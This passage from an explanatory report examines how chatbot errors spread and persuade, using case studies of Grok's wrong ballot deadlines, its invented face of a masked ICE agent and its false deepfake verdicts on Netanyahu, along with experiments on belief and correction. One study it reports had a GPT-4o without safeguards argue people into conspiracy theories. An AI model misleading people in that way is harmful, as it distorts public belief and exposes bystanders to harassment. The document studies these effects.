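The officials wrote that the copies had reached "millions of people", but they didn't explain how they got this figure or name anyone who had shared the answer. They also wrote that the false information had affected 37 million constituents. That is roughly the combined population of the five states, so it can't be a count of people who saw the error.

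The correction on 31 July changed Grok's later answers but not the copies of the wrong answer already in circulation. No record shows how many people who saw a copy later learned that it was wrong. Fernando (2024) reported for the Associated Press that X changed Grok again after receiving the letter.

The letter gives no example of a voter harmed by the error. The deadlines applied to political parties, so voters could not miss one by believing Grok. Someone might have lost interest in the election after reading that the Democrats had no replacement candidate in their state, but the news soon contradicted this, and so did the ballot. A false deadline for voter registration could have done more damage even if far fewer people had seen it.

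### A face that Grok made up

On 7 January 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in every video of the shooting. People on X uploaded stills from the videos and asked Grok to remove the mask. AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter* (2026) quotes one of these requests and describes the realistic picture of an unmasked man that Grok produced. Lead Stories found a version of the picture whose poster wrote in the caption that they had asked Grok to make it.

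Grok did what users asked, and they knew the picture came from an AI, so it didn't get a fact wrong in the usual sense. But no software can recover a face that the camera never recorded. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that these tools tend to invent facial details, so the result may look sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone. The picture became a false claim once people posted it as the agent's real face.

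One of them, Claude Taylor, who runs a political action committee opposed to Donald Trump, posted AI-generated images of the agent with the words "We need his name". The post got more than 1.3 million views. Taylor later said he had deleted it after learning that the images were AI-generated, but AFP found it was still visible. AFP reported that Grok had made many of the fabricated images but did not establish whether it made the ones in Taylor's post. NewsGuard counted 4.24 million views for four AI-generated falsehoods about the shooting, a total that includes fakes made with other tools and posts on other platforms.

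By that night, the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. NPR could not find out where the name came from. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thought people had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) lends this some support, noting that a gun shop owner in Missouri named Steven Grove resembles the man in the picture. Grove himself saw less of a likeness and pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair.

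He woke up on 8 January to find accusations all over his personal and business Facebook pages. He and his family received threats, and Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. A second Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, became a target too, probably because people searched for the name and found a prominent man in the right city. One post proposed finding his address, and thousands of other hostile posts followed. People called for a boycott of his newspaper even after it denied any connection with the agent.

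The correction came quickly, but too late for the gun shop owner. On 8 January, the *Star Tribune* and other news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, and PolitiFact, which Tuquero writes for, declared the pictures fake. There are no figures for how many people who saw the false picture also saw the correction.

This is the best-documented harm of the five cases, but Grok's share of it is uncertain. Most of the harm came from the name, and nobody has shown that Grok supplied it. If DiResta is right, Grok could probably have spared the two men by refusing to invent a face. But if somebody guessed the name, the picture only made the guess more convincing.

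### Cargo planes that never reached Iran

When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, six repeated a rumour, started by people, that China was flying military aid to Iran. Lin, in *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*, traces it to anonymous accounts on X that posted a screenshot on 14 June 2025 from Flightradar24, an aircraft-tracking website, with a plane icon over Iran. The plane belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline has a minority stake. Flightradar24 explained that it had lost the plane's signal and that the screenshot showed only an estimated route. None of the flights in the posts had entered Iranian airspace.

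The pro-Iran commentator Jackson Hinkle repeated the claim on X that day, and his post got 688,300 views. On 17 June the British newspaper *The Telegraph* reported it, and the Australian site News.com.au then cited *The Telegraph*. Around the same time, X users asked Grok and Perplexity about the rumour, and both confirmed versions of it. Perplexity's reply referred to "multiple credible reports", according to NewsGuard.

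If those were the newspaper reports, the claim went from anonymous accounts to journalists to chatbots, then back to people on X trying to check it. The claim was based entirely on one misread screenshot. Lin gives no exact time for the replies, so they may have come before the newspaper reports. DeepSeek, one of the chatbots that failed NewsGuard's test on 20 June, added that the planes had never been seen entering European airspace, which made the story sound more suspicious.

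There is no view count for the replies from Grok or Perplexity. Matching the views of Hinkle's post alone would take about 4,700 Grok replies with the average 147 impressions each, so the chatbots probably added little to the number of people who heard the rumour. They may have had more effect on belief, because people who ask whether a claim is true are often undecided.

Cargolux published a denial, and *The Telegraph* added it to its article along with more flight data. But apparently neither *The Telegraph* nor News.com.au had issued a correction as of 23 June. Nobody recorded whether the two bots ever corrected their replies, and no report describes any harm from the rumour.

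### A prime minister who couldn't prove he was alive

A chatbot can also do harm by rejecting something true. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour to a false report about his brother on 9 March and his absence from a meeting on 11 March. After he appeared in a video on 12 March, people claimed that one frame showed six fingers on his hand, and concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must therefore be dead.

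Snopes and PolitiFact quickly showed that Netanyahu had five fingers, and that the apparent sixth was the bulge of his palm. Grok then told a user on 13 March that the hand "clearly shows six fingers", according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026). On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café near Jerusalem, holding up both hands. When asked about it, Grok said it was "100 per cent sure" the video was a deepfake, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. One of Grok's reasons was that the post it was checking described the video as unreleased AI technology. Two days later, Grok dismissed a video of Netanyahu with the US ambassador as AI-generated satire.

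Grok's three mistakes were about different videos, but they all supported the same rumour. Someone who doubted its first answer and waited for better evidence would have got another wrong answer each time.

A correction existed before Grok's first mistake but had no visible effect on its answers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* notes that Reuters later verified when and where the café video was filmed. The café also published its own photographs of the visit. Chowdhury's publication, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, had three teams of experts analyse the video, and none found significant signs of AI manipulation. Community Notes made the same kind of mistake as Grok. When Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March, X attached a note calling it fake because his ring seemed to disappear in some frames. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people who write notes often cite Grok, though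 nobody has shown that this happened in this case.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, although that count must include posts that mocked or denied the rumour. One post that linked the supposed death to an interrupted television interview with the US treasury secretary got 8.3 million views. Neither figure measures how many people saw Grok's replies.

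Chowdhury and Tuquero give different impressions of how much Grok mattered. Chowdhury argues that Grok and the existing rumours had prepared people to distrust the café video, and describes a loop in which people doubted a video, Grok's answers confirmed their doubts, and they looked for more flaws. Tuquero's timeline explains the rumour's growth without giving Grok any role. The dates are compatible with both accounts. People suspected that Netanyahu was dead before Grok's answers about his fingers, and many would probably have distrusted the café video even without Grok.

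The AI Incident Database lists Netanyahu and the public among those harmed but does not specify the harm. The most visible harm was that a government at war repeatedly had to prove its leader was alive.

### Answers that apparently went nowhere

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a similar pair of mistakes Grok made that month about a fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone had posted a video of the fire on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok confirmed the caption. When another user asked whether a photograph of the fire was real, Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated, an error that apparently originated with Grok.

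Full Fact matched the video to footage used by the BBC and located the photograph on a street near the station. It published its findings on 9 March. Grok apologised for misidentifying the video. Full Fact did not report view counts, any well-known account repeating either mistake, or any harm. The mistakes may have spread further than anyone noticed, but people have less reason to be angry about a fire placed in the wrong location than about a photo said to show a killer, and many people in Glasgow could see what had burned down. Grok's apology could reach people who read that conversation, but it wouldn't necessarily change the answer Grok gave the next person who asked.

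Correct answers can also fail to spread. In October 2026 a fake television report accused Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, of sexually assaulting former staff members. Lead Stories established from timestamps that an account on X had posted the report by the evening of 26 October. NewsGuard linked it to a Russian influence operation the next day. X suspended the account. Grok correctly called the accusations fabricated when the journalist Craig Unger asked about them.

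Grok also told Unger that it doesn't post corrections unless someone asks. *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (Unger, 2026) cites Grok for the claim that four accounts spreading the accusations had more than 3 million views, while two posts debunking them had about 5,000. A chatbot's account of view counts is poor evidence, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a correct answer that reaches only the person who asked can't do much about a video that is spreading to other people.

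### Why reported cases can't give a rate

The records of the five errors have gaps in much the same places.

| Case | Chatbot's part | Largest audience on record | Time to first correction | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot deadlines, 2024 | Originated the claim | "Millions" for copies of the answer | 10 days | None |
| Cargo planes, 2025 | Endorsed a rumour | 688,300 views for one human post | Unknown | None |
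| Unmasked agent, 2026 | Made the picture on request | 1.3 million views for one human post | 1 day | Threats, harassment, a lost account |
| Netanyahu videos, 2026 | Endorsed a rumour | 8.3 million views for one human post | About 1 day | No specific damage |
| Glasgow fire, 2026 | Endorsed one error, apparently originated another | Unknown | Unknown | None |

In none of these cases did anyone publish view counts for the chatbot's own replies or count how many people saw both the error and a correction. The large numbers are all for posts by people. This fits the idea that a chatbot's error usually needs a person to spread it, but reporters also find a popular human post much more easily than a popular reply deep in a thread.

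These cases are unrepresentative because of how they come to light. A wrong answer that misled 40 people is unlikely to appear in Lead Stories or the AI Incident Database. Lead Stories says it looks for false stories, pictures and videos that are "going viral". The database generally accepts only incidents that someone else has already reported, and its entry on Netanyahu relies on two news articles.

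This can make errors seem far more likely to spread than they are. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 wrong answers spread widely, and that journalists report half of those ten but only one in 1,000 of the rest. They would then publish about 15 stories, five of them about errors that spread widely. A reader of those stories would think that a third of errors spread widely, when the true figure is one in 1,000.

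Journalists can also miss errors that do spread. They are unlikely to find a mistake that everybody believes, one that a chatbot repeats in thousands of private conversations, or one in a language with few fact-checkers. The reported cases therefore make a typical error seem to spread further than it does, and there may be more widely spread errors than those cases suggest.

Calculating a rate also requires knowing how often people ask chatbots about current events, and neither social media companies nor chatbot makers had shared that data, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2025). The same data is missing from Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which discusses another fake video from October 2026. The video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and had more than 850,000 viewers in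 its first day. Nearly 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. The article concludes that chatbots helped the accusation reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. But NewsGuard's test shows only what the chatbots answered, and there is no count of how many other people asked.

Case reports are much better evidence that an error can spread by a particular route than of how often it does. The ballot deadline case shows that a private answer can spread through copies, and the Minneapolis picture shows that something a chatbot invented can circulate alongside a false accusation that harms real people. One well-documented case is enough to establish either point. Adding more cases would not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar answers never spread.

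To estimate that, researchers would have to take a random sample of replies, find the wrong ones and follow each of them, including any quotes and screenshots. If 10% of replies are wrong and one wrong reply in 10,000 spreads widely, they would have to check about 300,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that spread widely.

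## Experiments on whether people believe a chatbot's verdict

Journalists who traced individual errors could show who had posted a chatbot's answer, but not how many readers believed it. To measure belief, researchers run experiments in which they show people a claim, add a chatbot's verdict for some of them, and compare how many in each group believe the claim. Verdicts from recent chatbots seem to change minds about as much as professional fact-checks do. Wrong verdicts also change minds, sometimes as much as correct ones.

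### An early test with a weak model

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline's claim was "likely to be true". Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and some could click to see it.

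| Headlines | ChatGPT called them true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT called them false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones scores 35 points. Participants who saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline scored 4.5 points lower than those who saw no fact-checks, though the difference may be due to chance (95% interval −10.0 to +0.9). Among those who could choose whether to look, the difference was 0.3 points.

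Six headlines account for most of the drop in discernment. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it labeled uncertain rose by 9.12. Averaged over all the headlines, these two effects lowered discernment by about 3.5 points.

ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did little to offset this. Fact-checks written by people hardly changed belief in false headlines either. They raised discernment by 18 points, but nearly 16 of those points came from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had few chances to increase belief in true ones.

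This comparison doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than chatbots, because participants didn't know who had written the human fact-checks. Those fact-checks also opened with a clear verdict, and DeVerna and colleagues collected responses to them a year after the other responses.

Participants were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed, but also 10 points more willing to share false ones it was unsure about.

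Participants who chose to open ChatGPT's answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline than those who didn't, even when the answer correctly called the headline false. People may have been more curious about headlines they already believed, so the answers may not have increased belief. Comparing X users who ask Grok about a post with users who don't would be misleading for the same reason.

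### Later tests and the effect of naming the chatbot

Renault and colleagues found clearer benefits in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Chatbot fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. That comparison is rough because the other studies used different claims and participants.

When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. Republicans use Grok for fact-checks more than Democrats do, and Rand, one of the three researchers, wrote in a summary of the results that trust in Grok is also highly polarized. Republicans were therefore probably more willing to accept its verdicts.

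Every public reply from Grok carries its name, so the version of the experiment that named the chatbot is closer to what people see on X. A correct reply under a political post may persuade far more readers from one party than from the other.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's politics affect how people respond to it. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect a right-leaning one. Both also used fact-checking sites such as Snopes when they could. Each of the 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one and then rated it again. In the first experiment participants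 used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

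The chatbots' verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. When they were wrong about a true headline, trust fell by about as much as it rose when they were right. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had a smaller effect, perhaps because some participants noticed that something was wrong.

No group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, but rating a headline twice wouldn't by itself make trust rise after one verdict and fall after the other. Some participants may still have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to.

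The chatbots' politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines that went against a participant's politics. Trust in these rose less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant than when they saw it as more moderate. Still, when people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

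This result may differ from the party split over Grok because participants had never heard of these two chatbots and learned about them only from a list of news outlets, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and its owner. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot became less persuasive when people read beforehand that such systems were biased against their party. What people have heard about a chatbot's politics may therefore matter more than the slant of its answers.

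### Why the results differ

The quality of the models is the most obvious difference. In 2023, ChatGPT could not search the web and confirmed 15% of the true headlines. The chatbots that He and colleagues built could search it, and they confirmed at least 80%. DeVerna called the version of ChatGPT he had tested "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*.

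But accuracy can't explain everything. If participants in the first experiment by He and colleagues had seen true, false and unsure verdicts in the proportions that ChatGPT gave, and had reacted to each kind as they actually did, their trust in true headlines would have fallen by 0.46 points and their trust in false ones by 0.75. So they would still have become better at telling the two apart. The reactions in the second experiment imply an even larger improvement.

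The two teams also used different measures: one used a five-point scale, which can register a small loss of trust that the other's yes-or-no question about belief would miss. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also had to talk to the chatbot, while those in the earlier study only had to read an answer.

However, static material and links may work as well as a chatbot. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared the three in India, Singapore and the United States. All three reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount, between 0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations. None had a clear effect in the United States, where the experiment took place during a national election.

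How a chatbot words an uncertain answer probably also matters. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and belief in false headlines rose. The newer chatbots began such answers with the label "Unverifiable", and trust in false headlines fell by an average of 0.49 points in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. Readers may take "it is possible" as mild support and "unverifiable" as a warning. In the first experiment, the label also lowered trust in true headlines.

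Telling people that a verdict comes from an AI may help with some audiences. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Labels attributed to AI worked best, and those attributed to independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. But in a British experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to change their minds.

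### How accurate an assistant has to be

An assistant whose wrong verdicts are as persuasive as its correct ones can still do more good than harm. Suppose that 100 people read each of its verdicts on voter registration deadlines. A correct verdict leads ten of them to give up a false belief, and a wrong one leads ten to give up a true belief. If 60 verdicts out of 100 are correct, the assistant helps 600 people and misleads 400. At 50% accuracy the two numbers are equal, so it does more good than harm if it is right more than half the time. More generally,

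break-even accuracy = people misled by a wrong verdict / (people helped by a correct verdict + people misled by a wrong verdict)

Some evidence suggests that the effects can be equal. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When told to argue for the theory, a version without its usual safeguards raised belief as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Using the changes in trust from He and colleagues' first experiment gives a break-even accuracy of 51% for true headlines and 37% for false ones.

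The calculation changes if most readers already know the truth. If 70 of the 100 readers have the right deadline, a correct verdict can help only the other 30, while a wrong one can mislead 70. Suppose that a verdict persuades the same share of those who disagree with it whether it is right or wrong. Then

net gain in people who are right = share persuaded × (assistant's accuracy − readers' accuracy)

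The assistant now has to be more accurate than its readers to do more good than harm. If it persuades 20% of those who disagree and is right 65% of the time, roughly Grok's accuracy in the first comparison with fact-checkers, the number of people with the right deadline falls by one per 100 readers. If it is right 73% of the time, as in the later comparison, the number rises by 0.6 per 100. The assistant therefore has little net effect, although it changes many minds in both directions.

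This may be too pessimistic about Grok. Many people who ask it about a post are unsure of the answer, so a wrong verdict harms them less than it harms readers who are mostly right. The formula also assumes that Grok is equally likely to be wrong whether or not readers know the answer. If it errs mostly on convincing fakes, many of the people it misleads would have been wrong anyway. For example, if 70% of readers are right about the claims Grok judges correctly but only 40% are right about those it gets wrong, the break-even accuracy falls from 70% to 57%.

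ChatGPT's results in 2023 show why a chatbot's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it helps people judge headlines. The reanalysis *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at 52% by counting every unsure answer as wrong. Without those answers, 21 of its 25 verdicts were correct (84%). Even so, its verdicts didn't improve people's discernment, because 18 of the 21 correct ones were about false headlines, where fact-checks changed few minds.

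Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. A voter who wrongly believes the deadline has passed may lose their vote, while one who wrongly believes it is still a week away may check again in time. In the simplest version of the example, if a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant has to be right 75% of the time for the good to equal the harm.

### Whether accuracy spreads to other people

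These experiments tested people who saw a verdict themselves. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, came closer to testing spread through a network. They recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election and put them in groups of 10 to 28. Each person rated how strongly they believed a political statement, saw three other responses, rated it again and then chose three accounts to follow. The process continued for two more rounds with new statements.

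In the control groups, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment groups, one came from a chatbot, which tailored its argument to the reader. The researchers gave the chatbot the correct answer in advance, so it was always right. On a five-point scale, people who saw the chatbot's responses moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw only other people's. About 70% of people in the treatment groups followed the chatbot at least once.

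This is encouraging for assistants that give correct answers, but it doesn't show that accurate beliefs spread to people who never use one, because everyone in the treatment groups had their own chatbot. Someone whose beliefs improved might have learned from a better-informed peer, but the simpler explanation is that they learned from their chatbot's message.

Proma and colleagues also found that people who had a chatbot followed more accurate peers. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, the peers they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control groups. If talking to a chatbot led people to choose better sources, it could influence them beyond the answers it gave.

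However, the researchers probably overestimated the gap because they left out the most accurate account that each person followed when calculating these averages. This removed the chatbot for people who followed it, leaving two ordinary peers, but removed the best of three peers for people in a control group, leaving the two worst. If people picked peers at random and scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4, the two ordinary peers would average 2.0 and the two worst of three would average 2.6. Participants followed the chatbot in only about half of the rounds, so on these assumptions the method would create a gap of about 0.3, well over half of the 0.46 that the researchers found.

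A direct test would give a chatbot to half the people in each group and check whether the other half became more accurate. It would also need groups in which the chatbot was sometimes wrong, because correct answers may spread from person to person more or less easily than mistakes do.

### What survey settings leave out

People in these experiments paid more attention to the verdicts than most users of X would, because they had agreed to take part and the researchers either showed them a verdict or required them to ask for one. ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on true headlines changed the minds of about 13% of the people who saw them. The earlier illustration assumed that 2% of the people who come across a wrong answer in a thread believe it. If the 13% rate held on X for people who paid as much attention as the participants, about one in six of those who come across a wrong answer would have to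 pay that much attention for 2% to believe it, but nobody has measured the real share.

The experiments also tested verdicts without the argument that usually surrounds them on X. There, Grok's reply may appear among comments that mock it, quote a different answer Grok gave or link to a news report. These comments could make readers doubt a correct verdict or help them recognise a wrong one. Readers on X also get fewer sources to help them decide whether to believe a verdict. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 93.8% of the chatbots' first answers met the requirement to cite at least three sources, while fewer than a third of the Grok answers in *Fact-check?* named or linked to even one.

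Most of the experiments used political headlines and American participants. They provide little evidence about pictures and videos, which cause many of Grok's mistakes. Participants also risked nothing by being wrong. Someone deciding whether to register to vote has more reason to check the answer than someone rating headlines for a few dollars.

Asking people what they would share doesn't show what they would actually post. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stated willingness to share news correlates with actual sharing, but an 11-point rise in willingness would not necessarily produce an 11-point rise in reposts. A later experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* came somewhat closer to measuring real posting by asking people to write a social media post before and after talking to the chatbot.

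Single-session experiments also can't show the effects of daily chatbot use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose by an average of 21%, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small, and participants may have tired of the task. If the decline is real, people who rely on an assistant could become worse at noticing its errors.

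## Experiments on what remains after a correction

People can accept that a claim is false and still reason as if it were true. This continued-influence effect limits what a correction can undo, even among people who read, believe and remember the correction. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented news reports, but in a few recent experiments the false claim came from a chatbot.

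### The warehouse fire

In the classic experiment, described in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) and more fully in a 1994 account, Johnson and Seifert gave 61 students 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. An early message suggested that a short circuit in a closet had started the fire, and the next reported that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, a police investigator said that the closet had been empty.

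One group read this correction, and a second group read the same story without it. A third group learned from the start that the closet was empty, and read about paint and gas cylinders only as goods sold in a shop across the street. The students then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and a coder counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas.

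| Where the story placed the paint and gas | Average number of answers that relied on them |
|---|---|
| In the closet, with no correction | 3.88 |
| In the closet, with a later correction | 3.40 |
| In a shop across the street | 1.13 |

The difference between the first two groups may be due to chance. If the third group shows how students would have answered without the false claim, the correction removed only about 17% of the claim's effect. Yet 80% of the students who had read the correction could recall it.

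When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. The false claim mostly affected their answers to other questions. Most experiments with chatbots ask people only whether they believe a claim, so they can make a correction look more complete than it is.

Johnson and Seifert then tested, with 81 other students, whether supplying a different cause helps. Students who read only that the closet had been empty gave, on average, 4.14 answers that relied on the paint and gas, almost as many as the 4.32 from students who saw no correction. Students who also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, a sign of arson, gave 2.60, close to the 2.10 from students who read about the rags but never about the paint. But students with the arson explanation mentioned the paint or gas, without noting the correction, about as often as those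 who had no other explanation.

### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's mental account of an event. If it rules out the supposed cause of a fire without supplying another, people may keep using the old cause because their account makes no sense without one. This would explain why the arson evidence helped so much.

The other explanation is that people keep both the claim and the correction in memory but fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. A question about the fire may bring the claim to mind automatically because it feels familiar, while remembering the correction takes effort. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evidence that fits this account. The effect is stronger in older people, after repeated exposure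 to the claim and after a longer delay before the test. The students' good recall of the correction doesn't rule out this explanation, since someone can remember a correction when asked about it and still not think of it while explaining an explosion.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Their 435 participants read an invented report about a waterworks that had shut down after fish died in the water. An early statement blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and a later one withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was before reading each statement, and others learned it afterwards but well before the final questions.

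The source mattered only to participants who knew it beforehand. If the effect arose when people searched their memory for an answer, the source should also have mattered to those who learned of it late. Among participants who knew the source beforehand, a credible accuser strengthened the effect and a credible source for the retraction weakened it. How participants understood the story after the retraction accounted for all of the accuser's influence and part of the retractor's. This is good evidence for the gap explanation, although that explanation leaves some results unexplained. It doesn't rule out retrieval failures, and a person who read a correction last week has had more time to forget it.

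When a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, a correction can easily replace it with the right date. It was harder to replace the face Grok had invented for a masked immigration agent in Minneapolis. People could be told that the picture was fake, but they didn't know who the agent was until news organisations identified him.

### How much usually remains

The warehouse result is extreme. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections usually do reduce people's reliance on a false claim, though often not to the level of people who never saw it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The average remaining influence was a correlation of −0.05 (p = 0.045), or about a tenth of a standard deviation.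 This means a randomly chosen person who saw both the claim and its correction would have about a 53% chance of being more influenced by the claim than someone who saw neither, where 50% would mean no lasting effect.

That average covers very different cases. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the claim several times or from a credible source. Correlated errors could easily create these worse conditions. A voter might get the wrong deadline from Grok, then from a friend who had also asked Grok, then from a screenshot, before seeing any correction. In the 2024 ballot deadline case, the first correction took ten days.

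Psychologists still disagree about how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (December 2025), Chan and Albarracin responded to critics of their meta-analysis on that subject.

How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain. Ecker and colleagues report that it can last several weeks but sometimes wears off sooner. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* describes two experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks. That may be long enough to help a voter who has five days left to register, but not to counter a rumour that returns before every election.

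### What makes a correction work

Ecker and colleagues recommend giving the correct facts, ideally with another explanation of what happened, and showing why the false claim is wrong. A correction should warn readers before it repeats the claim, repeat it only once and finish with the truth. The source should be credible, and its trustworthiness may matter more than its expertise. On social media, they also advise correcting early and linking to expert sources.

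A good correction would give the voter the right date, explain that the wrong one came from last year's calendar, and link to the election office, rather than just say "That's false." A chatbot with the right information can write this in seconds, although Grok usually leaves out its sources.

Corrections rarely seem to backfire by making people believe a false claim more strongly, though some early studies raised that fear. Ecker and colleagues describe a developing consensus that even corrections that challenge someone's worldview usually help a little. Corrections also don't generally spread a false belief to people who had never heard of it, so showing one to a wide audience does little harm.

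A chatbot may still provoke resistance if it argues about values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot. A third of the conservatives who talked to a chatbot favouring cuts hardened their position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to one favouring increases. These chatbots were promoting a policy, not correcting a mistake, so a reply that sticks to the registration date should carry less risk than one that adds an opinion about the party that set it.

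### Undoing what a chatbot has argued

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested corrections of beliefs induced by a chatbot in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of the conspiracy study described earlier. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that the chatbot might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

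| Change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o without safeguards | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the debriefing that followed | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From the start to the end | −5.8 | −3.2 |

One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the debriefing. The average changes were much smaller, but in both experiments people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

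The false arguments may have kept some influence even though participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The debriefing gave them new reasons to doubt the theory, so they might have ended even lower if they had never heard the false arguments. Among participants who talked only to a chatbot that argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Those who heard the false arguments and then the debriefing ended about 6 and 10 points higher.

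Continued influence may explain part of that gap. Another possible reason is that the debriefing targeted the first chatbot's false claims, while the other conversation attacked the whole theory. Most of what the first chatbot told people was accurate but arranged to mislead, and rebutting false statements leaves the misleading true ones unanswered.

Participants also gave their final rating right after the corrective conversation, knowing that the first chatbot had probably told them something false. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is rarely a serious problem in online experiments. The researchers didn't measure whether the effect of the debriefing lasted.

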